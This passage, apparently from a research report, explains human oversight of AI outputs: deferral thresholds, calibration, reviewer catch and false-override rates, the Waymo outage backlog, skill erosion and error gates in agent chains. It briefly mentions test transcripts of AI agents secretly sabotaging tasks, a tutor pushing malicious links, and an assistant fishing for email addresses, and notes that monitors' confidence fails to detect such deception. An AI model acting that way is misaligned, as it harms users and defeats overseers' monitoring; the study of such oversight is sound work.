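| All 1,000 cases, invented reviewer | 50 | 27 | 92.3% |

Deferral works quite well here. The hypothetical reviewer raises accuracy slightly more by checking 200 cases than by checking all 1,000, because only 5% of the other 800 answers are wrong. That is below the 5.7% error rate at which this reviewer would fix as many answers as they spoil. But even a perfect reviewer can't raise accuracy above 96%, because the 40 errors the AI made confidently are never sent for review.

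How well deferral works depends on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC can measure this too. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example it is about 0.72. At 0.5, confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the 200 deferred cases would include only about 20 of the errors.

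### A test across eight sets of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on 1,586 questions from eight sets. Some questions required looking up facts, reading long stories, or solving puzzles and science problems. Others required judging from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its response. At least three people also answered each question. The researchers used 634 questions to calibrate the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then tested the results on the other 952.

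On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best deferral rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain could easily be noise.

Sending questions to people could have helped on only the 8.9% that GPT-5-mini got wrong and people got right. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy to about 78%, and the actual rules achieved roughly a twentieth of that improvement. They kept GPT-5-mini's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

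Confidence was least useful for detecting deception. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring it on 306 transcripts, and none had an AUROC above 0.523. In one set, where an AI agent might have been secretly sabotaging a task, GPT-5-mini was highly confident but right only 59.4% of the time. Calibration can't fix this, because it adjusts confidence scores without separating right answers from wrong ones.

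The mistakes followed patterns that a better deferral rule might use. On the fact questions, people could search the web, while GPT-5-mini had to rely on its training. All 12 that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong needed only a single lookup. Deferral raised accuracy on the fact questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, its largest gain on any set. In another set, people were better at spotting an assistant trying to get someone's email address, and the AI system was better at spotting suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest deferring by type of question, but they found these patterns after seeing the results and in small numbers of questions.

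### Helping people with the deferred questions

The researchers also tested two ways of helping people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. In top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split a question into parts, passed the parts it was unsure of to people, and combined the results into a final answer. The table shows individual people's accuracy on the 122 test questions in this group.

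| Who answers | GPT-5-mini right (46 questions) | GPT-5-mini wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with top-2 assistance | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People with subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The questions GPT-5-mini answered with low confidence were difficult, but most of them were difficult for people too. If unaided people's answers replaced the model's on these questions, they would correct 19.3% of its errors (the catch rate) and replace 56.5% of its correct answers with wrong ones (the false override rate). At those rates, deferring every question would raise accuracy only if GPT-5-mini were wrong on more than about 75% of them. It was wrong on 62%, so deferring them all to unaided people would have lowered accuracy.

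With top-2 assistance, the break-even rate falls to about 61%, so people do very slightly better than the AI system. Most of the improvement came from people accepting right answers. On questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, the increase was not statistically significant, and people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

Subtask delegation helped when a question consisted of separate lookups. On the fact questions in this group, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, up from 45% for people alone. On the 17 deception questions, the majority answer was always wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini misunderstood the task and split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so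 the people helping the model never saw that question, which they might have answered correctly.

All the participants were crowdworkers, and GPT-5-mini is a small model. Experts would probably have corrected more of its errors on the science questions, while a stronger model would have left fewer errors to correct. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

### A model that is always confident

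In some systems, confidence scores don't help identify which cases need human review. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple provides for app developers to run on users' devices. On 2,900 factual questions, the model reported 98.8% confidence on average, but 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Sending answers below 90% confidence to a person would therefore refer almost none of them, and a higher threshold would select cases more or less at random.

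Apple's model also gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions based on a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. Three other small models did so on 7% to 26%. Users had little chance of noticing the errors in Apple's model, because even a classifier given 15 visible features of each answer, including its length and hedging, did little better than chance at detecting them (AUROC 0.55).

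Pandey and colleagues got better results by asking the model each question five times and keeping an answer only if the attempts largely agreed. On 103 factual questions, they kept 29 answers, of which 24 were right. They withheld the other 74, which included 54 of the 59 wrong answers but also 20 right ones. The model presumably made the other five errors consistently. If the withheld questions went to a person, that person would receive 72% of all the questions.

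### Forecasts before and during a task

An AI agent may work for hours on a task, so it helps to know beforehand whether a person should do it instead. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most tended to give lower estimates for the tasks they went on to fail.

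The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks half of which the model could do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after its failures and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract. The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

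On longer tasks, which involved repairing real software, models updated their forecasts after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their ability to tell success from failure improved during the early steps, then fell below its starting level. With such a model, a rule that checks confidence late in a task could miss failures that an earlier check would have caught. Several of the Sonnet models judged their work more accurately when asked to reflect after submitting it. Barkan and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

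### Changing the rule when the data change

A learned deferral rule is also a trained model, so it too can be unreliable on cases unlike its training data. If a new type of fraud appears, the rule has no data on how well the analysts or the system handle it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) lists changing environments and limits on reviewers' time among the unsolved problems of learned deferral.

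*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) uses a large collection of eye-disease data to compare learned deferral with general measures of a model's uncertainty. It tests both approaches on familiar and unfamiliar data and concludes that the uncertainty measures "may be a promising choice". However, the heart-sound study found that a measure that works well on familiar data may not detect a shift in the data.

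Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue against relying on any single rule for deferring cases to people. Their two methods choose between deferral policies by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data rather than from randomness in the outcomes. For instance, an insurer might use learned deferral in normal conditions and switch to a more cautious policy when claims stop resembling past ones. In fraud-detection tests, both methods outperformed the leading alternatives and improved calibration. These results support changing the deferral policy when the data shift, although the tests covered only fraud detection.

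### When too many cases arrive at once

A shift usually affects many cases at the same time, so a system that correctly recognises its own uncertainty may defer far more cases than people can handle. Delays can begin well before reviewers reach full capacity. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait is

wait = time per review × *u* / (1 − *u*)

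where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that is in use. If a review takes 5 minutes on average, the wait is 5 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%.

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog grows until the surge ends. Suppose an insurer's reviewers can handle 120 claims an hour and normally receive 60. After a hailstorm, the system sends them 240 an hour for four hours. By then 480 claims are waiting, and a new one will take four hours to reach a reviewer. When arrivals return to 60 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 60 an hour, so clearing it takes another eight hours.

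A car at a junction can't wait as long as an insurance claim can. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars built up gradually. A Waymo director told a city hearing the following March that most of the cars drove on at first without requesting confirmation, but many more were requesting it by evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Other accounts support the company's description and show how serious the delays were. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. San Francisco's filing to the state regulator describes three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, though the city acknowledges its records are incomplete. The surge also delayed answers on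 Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to a hearing summary from the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

Going by Waymo's figures from February 2026, one remote agent is on duty for every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but not when a whole city loses its traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the disruption an "operational management failure".

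An organisation that expects surges can train extra reviewers or decide in advance what the system should do when nobody is available. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It also began giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The added information reduces the number of requests but also removes some human checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often an agent's reply prevented a mistake, which Waymo's account of the power cut does not report.

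Another option is to defer only a limited number of the most doubtful cases. This keeps the queue short but lets more errors through when the incoming cases shift. If the system in the 1,000-case example starts making 400 errors instead of 100, and people can still review only 200 cases, at least 200 errors will take effect, even if every deferred case is an error and the reviewers correct them all.

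### Random audits and known changes

To find confident errors, an organisation has to check some cases that its deferral rule would leave with the system. A random audit selects these cases without using the system's confidence. In the 1,000-case example, the system kept 800 cases and got 40 of them wrong. If auditors recognised every error they saw, a random audit of 100 of the 800 cases would find about 5 errors on average, while an audit of 20 would have about a 35% chance of finding none.

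The other 35 or so errors would still get through, but the organisation can use the result to tell when more review is needed. Suppose the estimated error rate for confident answers rises from 5% to 20%. Having the reviewer in this example check all of these answers would slightly lower accuracy at 5%, but would raise it by 7.6 percentage points at 20%. The organisation should then start reviewing them, even though the system is still confident.

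Auditors have to be more reliable than ordinary reviewers for this to work. If the invented reviewer audited 100 confident answers, 5 of them wrong, she would correct 2 or 3 of the wrong answers and wrongly change about 3 of the right ones. She would report close to 5 errors, but more than half would be false alarms. A second opinion, or the eventual outcome of each case, would give a better estimate.

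Audits take time to detect a change, but sometimes people know about it in advance. A hospital that is about to install a new scanner can have a radiologist check every image from it, whatever the system's confidence, until an audit shows that the system handles the new images well. Because the hospital knows when the scanner will arrive, it can also schedule extra radiologists for the first weeks. The same approach works for a new claim form or a change in the law, but someone has to know that the change affects the system and tell the people who run it.

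## Whether reviewers catch the errors put before them

A reviewer who receives a wrong answer still has to catch it. This takes several steps, and the reviewer can fail at any of them.

### The steps of a catch

The reviewer has to notice that an answer may be wrong, doubt the system rather than herself, find the right answer, and have the authority to change it. Let *n*, *d*, *r* and *a* be her chances of completing each step once she has completed the ones before it. The catch rate is then

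*s* = *n* · *d* · *r* · *a*

How much a change improves review depends on which step is failing. A reviewer with a 90% chance of success at each of four steps catches 66% of errors. If her chance of doubting the system is only 30%, she catches 22%. Noticing every error would then raise the share she catches to just 24%, while doubling her chance of doubting the system would raise it to 44%.

Automation bias often stops reviewers from noticing errors. Mosier and Skitka (1996) described it as a bias in which automation becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing", so the reviewer treats the system's answer as a reason not to look for herself. Some of these shortcuts feel like checking to the reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers who oversee coding agents often assume code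 is correct if it passes its tests, and treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

A reviewer who notices that the AI's answer conflicts with her own view may still decide that she is wrong. An answer she has already seen can also anchor her, so that she looks for evidence in its favour. If she rejects it, she needs a replacement. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one leaves the other, but a doctor who realises that a shadow on an X-ray isn't pneumonia still has to work out what it is.

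Even a reviewer who spots an error may not be free to correct it. On the Allegheny County hotline, for example, workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a mandatory label. Other reviewers may have the authority but no time to use it, because they have a long queue and only 30 seconds per case.

Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious will help them catch more errors, but it will also lead them to override more correct answers. As a result, it may lower overall accuracy.

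### A heart-sound assistant that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a medical AI system gradually fails. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations to control how many were wrong.

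The recordings came in four blocks of ten, half normal and half abnormal. The AI system was right about 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, makes reviewers form their own judgement first.

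Participants' average accuracy with the AI system fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. They did not outperform both the system and unaided people in any block. In the first block they did worse than the AI system alone, and in the other three they did better than it but worse than the cognitive-forcing group had done before seeing any recommendations. That group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the experiment, so the recordings had not become much harder.

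Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system had just been wrong ten times in a row.

In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the accuracy of 58.33% is also the catch rate. If participants caught errors at the same rate in the first block, where accuracy was 81.45%, they must have changed about 16% of the right recommendations to wrong answers. (The figure is between 9.5% and 20.6% whatever their catch rate was.) At these two rates, review neither raises nor lowers accuracy when the AI system is wrong 21.5% of the time. This fits the results, since review lowered accuracy at a 10% error rate and raised it at 40%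 and above.

Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the recommendation were right 52.08% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. Scores varied so much within each group that this gap could be due to chance, but the experiment showed no sign of the benefit Schlicker and colleagues had expected. They had expected it partly because Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in a 2021 paper that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

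A likely reason is that cognitive forcing helps participants notice when they disagree with the AI system but doesn't help them doubt it. A participant who has already written "normal" can see that the system disagrees, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should conclude that the system has an 86% chance of being right. If the system is really right only half the time, that chance is 20%, so deferring to it is sensible given what she has been told but makes her wrong in four out of five disagreements.

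The confidence ratings are consistent with this explanation. The cognitive-forcing group became less confident in their unaided answers before their trust in the system fell, even though those answers were not significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question themselves rather than the AI system.

The experiment tested one part of a diagnosis under artificial conditions. Participants could not examine a patient or see other clinical information, and real doctors also face fatigue and time pressure. The system always got worse in the same order and at the same rapid pace, while real faults may be subtler or come and go. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the system was always wrong, so their effect can't be separated from that of the constant errors. More than a third of the participants were still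 students, although experience made no difference to the results. No group used an AI system that stayed reliable, so it is unclear how many people would have reported a decline that never happened.

### Reviewing a system that is usually right

Review has a different problem when the AI system is strong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), who include Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that had been instructed to compare its diagnoses with theirs, point out disagreements and criticise both. Other physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where each answer came from.

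| Who produced the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using AI were significantly better than using ordinary sources. Neither differed significantly from the AI alone, though the researchers scored only 30 answers from the AI alone. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians who used an ordinary version of GPT-4 did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the difference. They may be right, but 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

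Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's answer improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%, so advice from a strong system can sometimes make physicians' answers worse. The trial can't show what share of errors physicians catch, because the researchers didn't plant any.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied a simpler task, asking 1,501 people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The table groups these estimates into three bands and shows what the researchers expected from the first stage of the experiment.

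| Average AI estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved accuracy when the AI was unsure but reduced it when the AI was confident. They would have done better to follow the AI on statements where its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They also put less effort into these statements, spending about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%.

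This drop in effort made people's own judgements only slightly less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the overall loss in accuracy to overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's estimates their proper weight would have added only 0.1.

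The fact-checkers trusted themselves too much, while the participants in the heart-sound experiment seem to have trusted themselves too little. The fact-checkers could look things up, which may have made them surer of their answers. An earlier study, also involving Agarwal and Moehring, found that professional radiologists gave AI too little weight but didn't overrate their own judgement. General advice to trust AI more, or less, would therefore help some reviewers and harm others.

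When a model improves, reviewers who used to help can start to do harm, even if they haven't changed. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to predict what would happen if people saw estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026.

| System | AI alone | People decide every case with its estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% |

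Review adds 0.8 percentage points with the old model and subtracts 3.4 with the new one. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are predictions based on the assumption that people would respond to a given estimate the same way whichever model produced it. When the researchers checked 20 of that model's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### Unfamiliar cases

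Reviewers should help more on unfamiliar cases, because the AI system makes more errors on them. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They recruited 1,296 crowdworkers for each of three tasks. In two, the workers used court records to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and in the third they identified people's professions from short biographies. The unfamiliar cases were defendants whose ages, or biographies whose lengths, differed from those in the AI's training data.

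| Task | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: AI alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records, ICPSR data | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Court records, COMPAS data | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but they still never did significantly better than the AI. In both sets of court records, the unfamiliar defendants were harder for people to judge as well.

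With the ICPSR records, the gap narrowed because people agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants. With the biographies, it narrowed because people accepted more of the right predictions, though they were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

On the unfamiliar ICPSR cases, the AI was wrong 45% of the time, and people who had its help were roughly as accurate as it was. For accuracy to stay the same at that error rate, they must have changed right predictions at about 0.8 times the rate at which they changed wrong ones. These reviewers could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones, and their review was not clearly worthwhile even when the AI was wrong that often.

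In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, cite it as a review of a literature that typically fails to find complementarity. The heart-sound experiment and the trial with physicians fit this pattern. The fact-checking experiment achieved complementarity by dividing the statements between people and the AI, as described below, but when people decided every statement with the AI's help, they did slightly worse than the AI alone.

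In theory, people can avoid this failure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people would never do worse with AI than without it if they knew exactly how their own errors, the AI's errors and the truth were related, and made the best use of that knowledge. But Byun and Wilder point out that people often don't know how good an AI system is at a new task, which can make its advice hard to use even for a perfectly rational person.

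They ask when such a person can be sure of improving a numerical forecast. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, γ the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and *v* the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. In their basic model, the person can be sure of a gain over working alone only if

γ < δ · *v*

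If δ is 0.5 and 60% of the variation in a person's forecasts is error, γ can be as high as 0.3. If only 20% is error, the limit is 0.1. Good forecasters therefore have less room to benefit from an AI that makes similar mistakes. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds as long as the AI's forecasts are positively related to the truth.

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI errors for GPT-5 models. It was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for a large set of questions about future events. Some overlap is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Still, these figures suggest that the correlation of about 0.15 estimated earlier from ten datasets doesn't apply everywhere.

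The researchers also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation to 0.50 for the future events and to −0.34 for the experiments, the only negative correlation any of their prompts produced. Combining the human and AI forecasts of the experiments then reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

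### Losing the practice

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation wears away reviewers' skills. Machines take over the routine work and leave people to step in when something goes wrong, but people need that routine work to stay in practice. As the machine improves, they get less practice before they are needed.

Bainbridge also worried that automated systems with former manual operators in charge are "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have", as quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The paper applies this concern to computer security, where AI agents could take over the junior tasks through which newcomers learn the job.

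A reviewer who loses skill catches fewer errors and overrides more correct answers. In the formula by Berger and colleagues from the first section, the catch rate depends on how often the reviewer would be right alone. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, and when she disagrees with the system she rejects half of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Her catch rate is then 40%, her false override rate is 6%, and review breaks even when the system is wrong 13% of the time. If her own accuracy falls to 65%, her catch rate drops to 32.5%, her false override rate rises to 10.5%, and the break-even point rises to 24%.

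Evidence of such losses comes from several professions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research finding that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of endoscopists as evidence that reduced practice can erode expertise even where safety is at stake. That study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the loss.

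Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent may produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. If developers then train the next model on those approvals, it could learn that bad actions are acceptable.

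This account is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that reports no new experiment. Some of the research the paper reviews is about people who write essays or chat with AI, and may not apply to people whose job is to oversee an agent. When the fact-checkers put in less effort, their judgement suffered little immediate harm. This is some evidence against a rapid effect, but it doesn't show what years of reduced practice would do.

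### What tests of the remedies show

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer did not help in the heart-sound experiment or the trial with physicians. In the trial, physicians who judged first scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's answer first. The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time otherwise. This happened even when the AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

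If reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, a formula could then combine the two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best such formula would be right about 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% achieved without it. Judging first might still help keep reviewers in practice. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiment was too short to test it.

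Showing reviewers more evidence has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues let some participants change the facts of a case and watch how the AI's prediction changed. Being able to do this did not improve accuracy or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. Participants working with the court records found the AI's help more useful with this feature, but they also paid more attention to characteristics such as a defendant's age or race. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the evidence of a fault was on the screen in every trial, but most participants did not report that the system had become less reliable.

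Showing the AI's confidence helped the fact-checkers, whose accuracy rose from 68.9% without AI to 72.3% with its exact confidence estimates. Showing only three levels of confidence worked just as well, at 72.5%. Evidence from outside the AI system may help more, as it seems to have on the Allegheny hotline.

Another option is to plant known errors among the cases and see whether reviewers catch them. Researchers measured the catch rates in the heart-sound experiment and *EduPanel* this way, and an organisation could do the same, as long as it removes the planted errors before they take effect. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50%, an estimate from 100 planted errors will usually be within 10 percentage points of it, and one from 20 planted errors within 22. The organisation also has to include answers it knows to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will get a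 perfect score.

These experiments did not test whether planted errors keep reviewers alert. In theory, planted errors should help people who miss errors because errors are rare. But feedback may not be enough to correct poor judgement. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, yet their accuracy at each level of AI confidence changed little over the course of the experiment.

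The evidence for giving people fewer cases is clearer. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that nobody reviewed.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
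| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with having people decide everything with its help. It also took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements made almost no difference.

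Participants judged eight statements under each arrangement, so the gain came from choosing the right statements for people, and the experiment doesn't show whether a shorter queue makes reviewers more careful. The experiment also relied on well-calibrated confidence. The researchers obtained this by checking the AI's scores against known answers, and the calibration may not hold on unfamiliar cases. The researchers predict that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division would send people 13.9% of statements and raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

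The remaining remedy is to give reviewers the authority to overrule or stop the system. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could overrule any recommendation without asking anyone, and they still missed more than 40% of the errors in the last block. Reviewers need that authority, but it doesn't help those who don't notice an error or who assume they are wrong when they disagree with the system.

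One person noticing a fault may be enough to stop a faulty system. If each of five independent reviewers has a 12.5% chance of reporting a decline without prompting, there is a 49% chance that at least one will report it. If the organisation asks them directly and each reviewer's chance rises to 37.5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 90%. Asking may produce false alarms, so someone should check the reports against recent outcomes before acting. That person also needs the power to switch the system off, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts after nurses complained.

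## How a check between steps stops an error from spreading

Many AI agents work in steps, using the result of each in the next. A mistake in an early step can therefore spoil later steps that would otherwise have gone well. A gate is a point in a workflow where a person or a program must check the work before it can continue.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

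0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

About a third of the tasks therefore contain at least one error, although each step looks very reliable on its own.

Real chains can do better than this, because later steps sometimes correct earlier ones. Let *q* be the share of tasks that are free of errors before a step, and *r* the chance that the step repairs an existing error. Then

share free of errors after the step = 0.98·*q* + *r*·(1 − *q*)

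This is the first section's formula for accuracy after review. Each step reviews the work it receives, with a catch rate of *r* and a false override rate of 2%. If *r* is 10%, about 85% of tasks are free of errors after 20 steps.

But *r* may be close to zero, because agents tend to build on what they receive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed agent runs, something earlier in the record contradicted the error. No agent acted on the contradiction in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs. These figures exclude successful runs, in which agents may have acted on similar contradictions.

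### One wrong figure in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, follow a wrong figure through a chain of four AI agents that write financial reports. The first agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The table shows what happens to the error, and the last column gives the measured chance that it gets past a gate placed after the agent in that row.

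| Agent | State of the error | Example | Chance of escaping the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw fact | Costs were $71.2 billion | 24.6% |
| Analyst | Derived figure | Costs rose 8.3% | 48.3% |
| Writer | Narrative | Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" | 89.3% |
| Reviewer | Invisible | The report is well structured and soundly reasoned | – |

Anyone with Boeing's annual filing can check the raw fact in a minute. Checking the 8.3% requires figures for two years, and "headwinds" isn't a number. The reviewer, also an AI agent, has no source documents and can only check whether the report is internally consistent.

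Singh and Pawar measured this decline by planting 346 wrong figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions about company filings. GPT-4o, working without the sources, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A simple program that compared numbers with the correct ones flagged 91.9% and 67.1%. Both detection rates fell most between the researcher and the analyst. Part of the decline may be harmless, because if the writer leaves a wrong figure out of the report, there is no error left to flag.

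The researchers then compared three arrangements, using the number-matching program as the gate.

| Arrangement | Planted errors still in the final report | Reports free of planted errors | Quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| A gate at each of the three handoffs | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the experiment doesn't isolate timing. The gates gave the next agent an instruction to use the right figure, while the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. A late reviewer who can send a report back might do much better. The quality score is also a poor guide here because it measures internal consistency, so a fluent report based on a false figure scores higher than an accurate report with a gap.

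Their model treats the error's progress as a Markov process, in which the chance of each change of state depends only on the current state. The chance of escaping all three gates is then

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

Multiplying the rates this way works only if each rate is a share of the errors that escaped the earlier gates, but each is a share of all 346 errors. The three gates together detected 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate alone, and missed the other 23.1%. Fewer than that survived to the final report, presumably because agents dropped some of the figures along the way. The later gates used the same program as the first and seem to have missed mostly the same errors, just as two similar AI models do.

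The escape rate of 89.3% also makes errors in prose look harder to find than they are. Only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text when the writer finished. The last gate flagged 10.7% of all planted errors, which is roughly 43% of those it could have found. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second.

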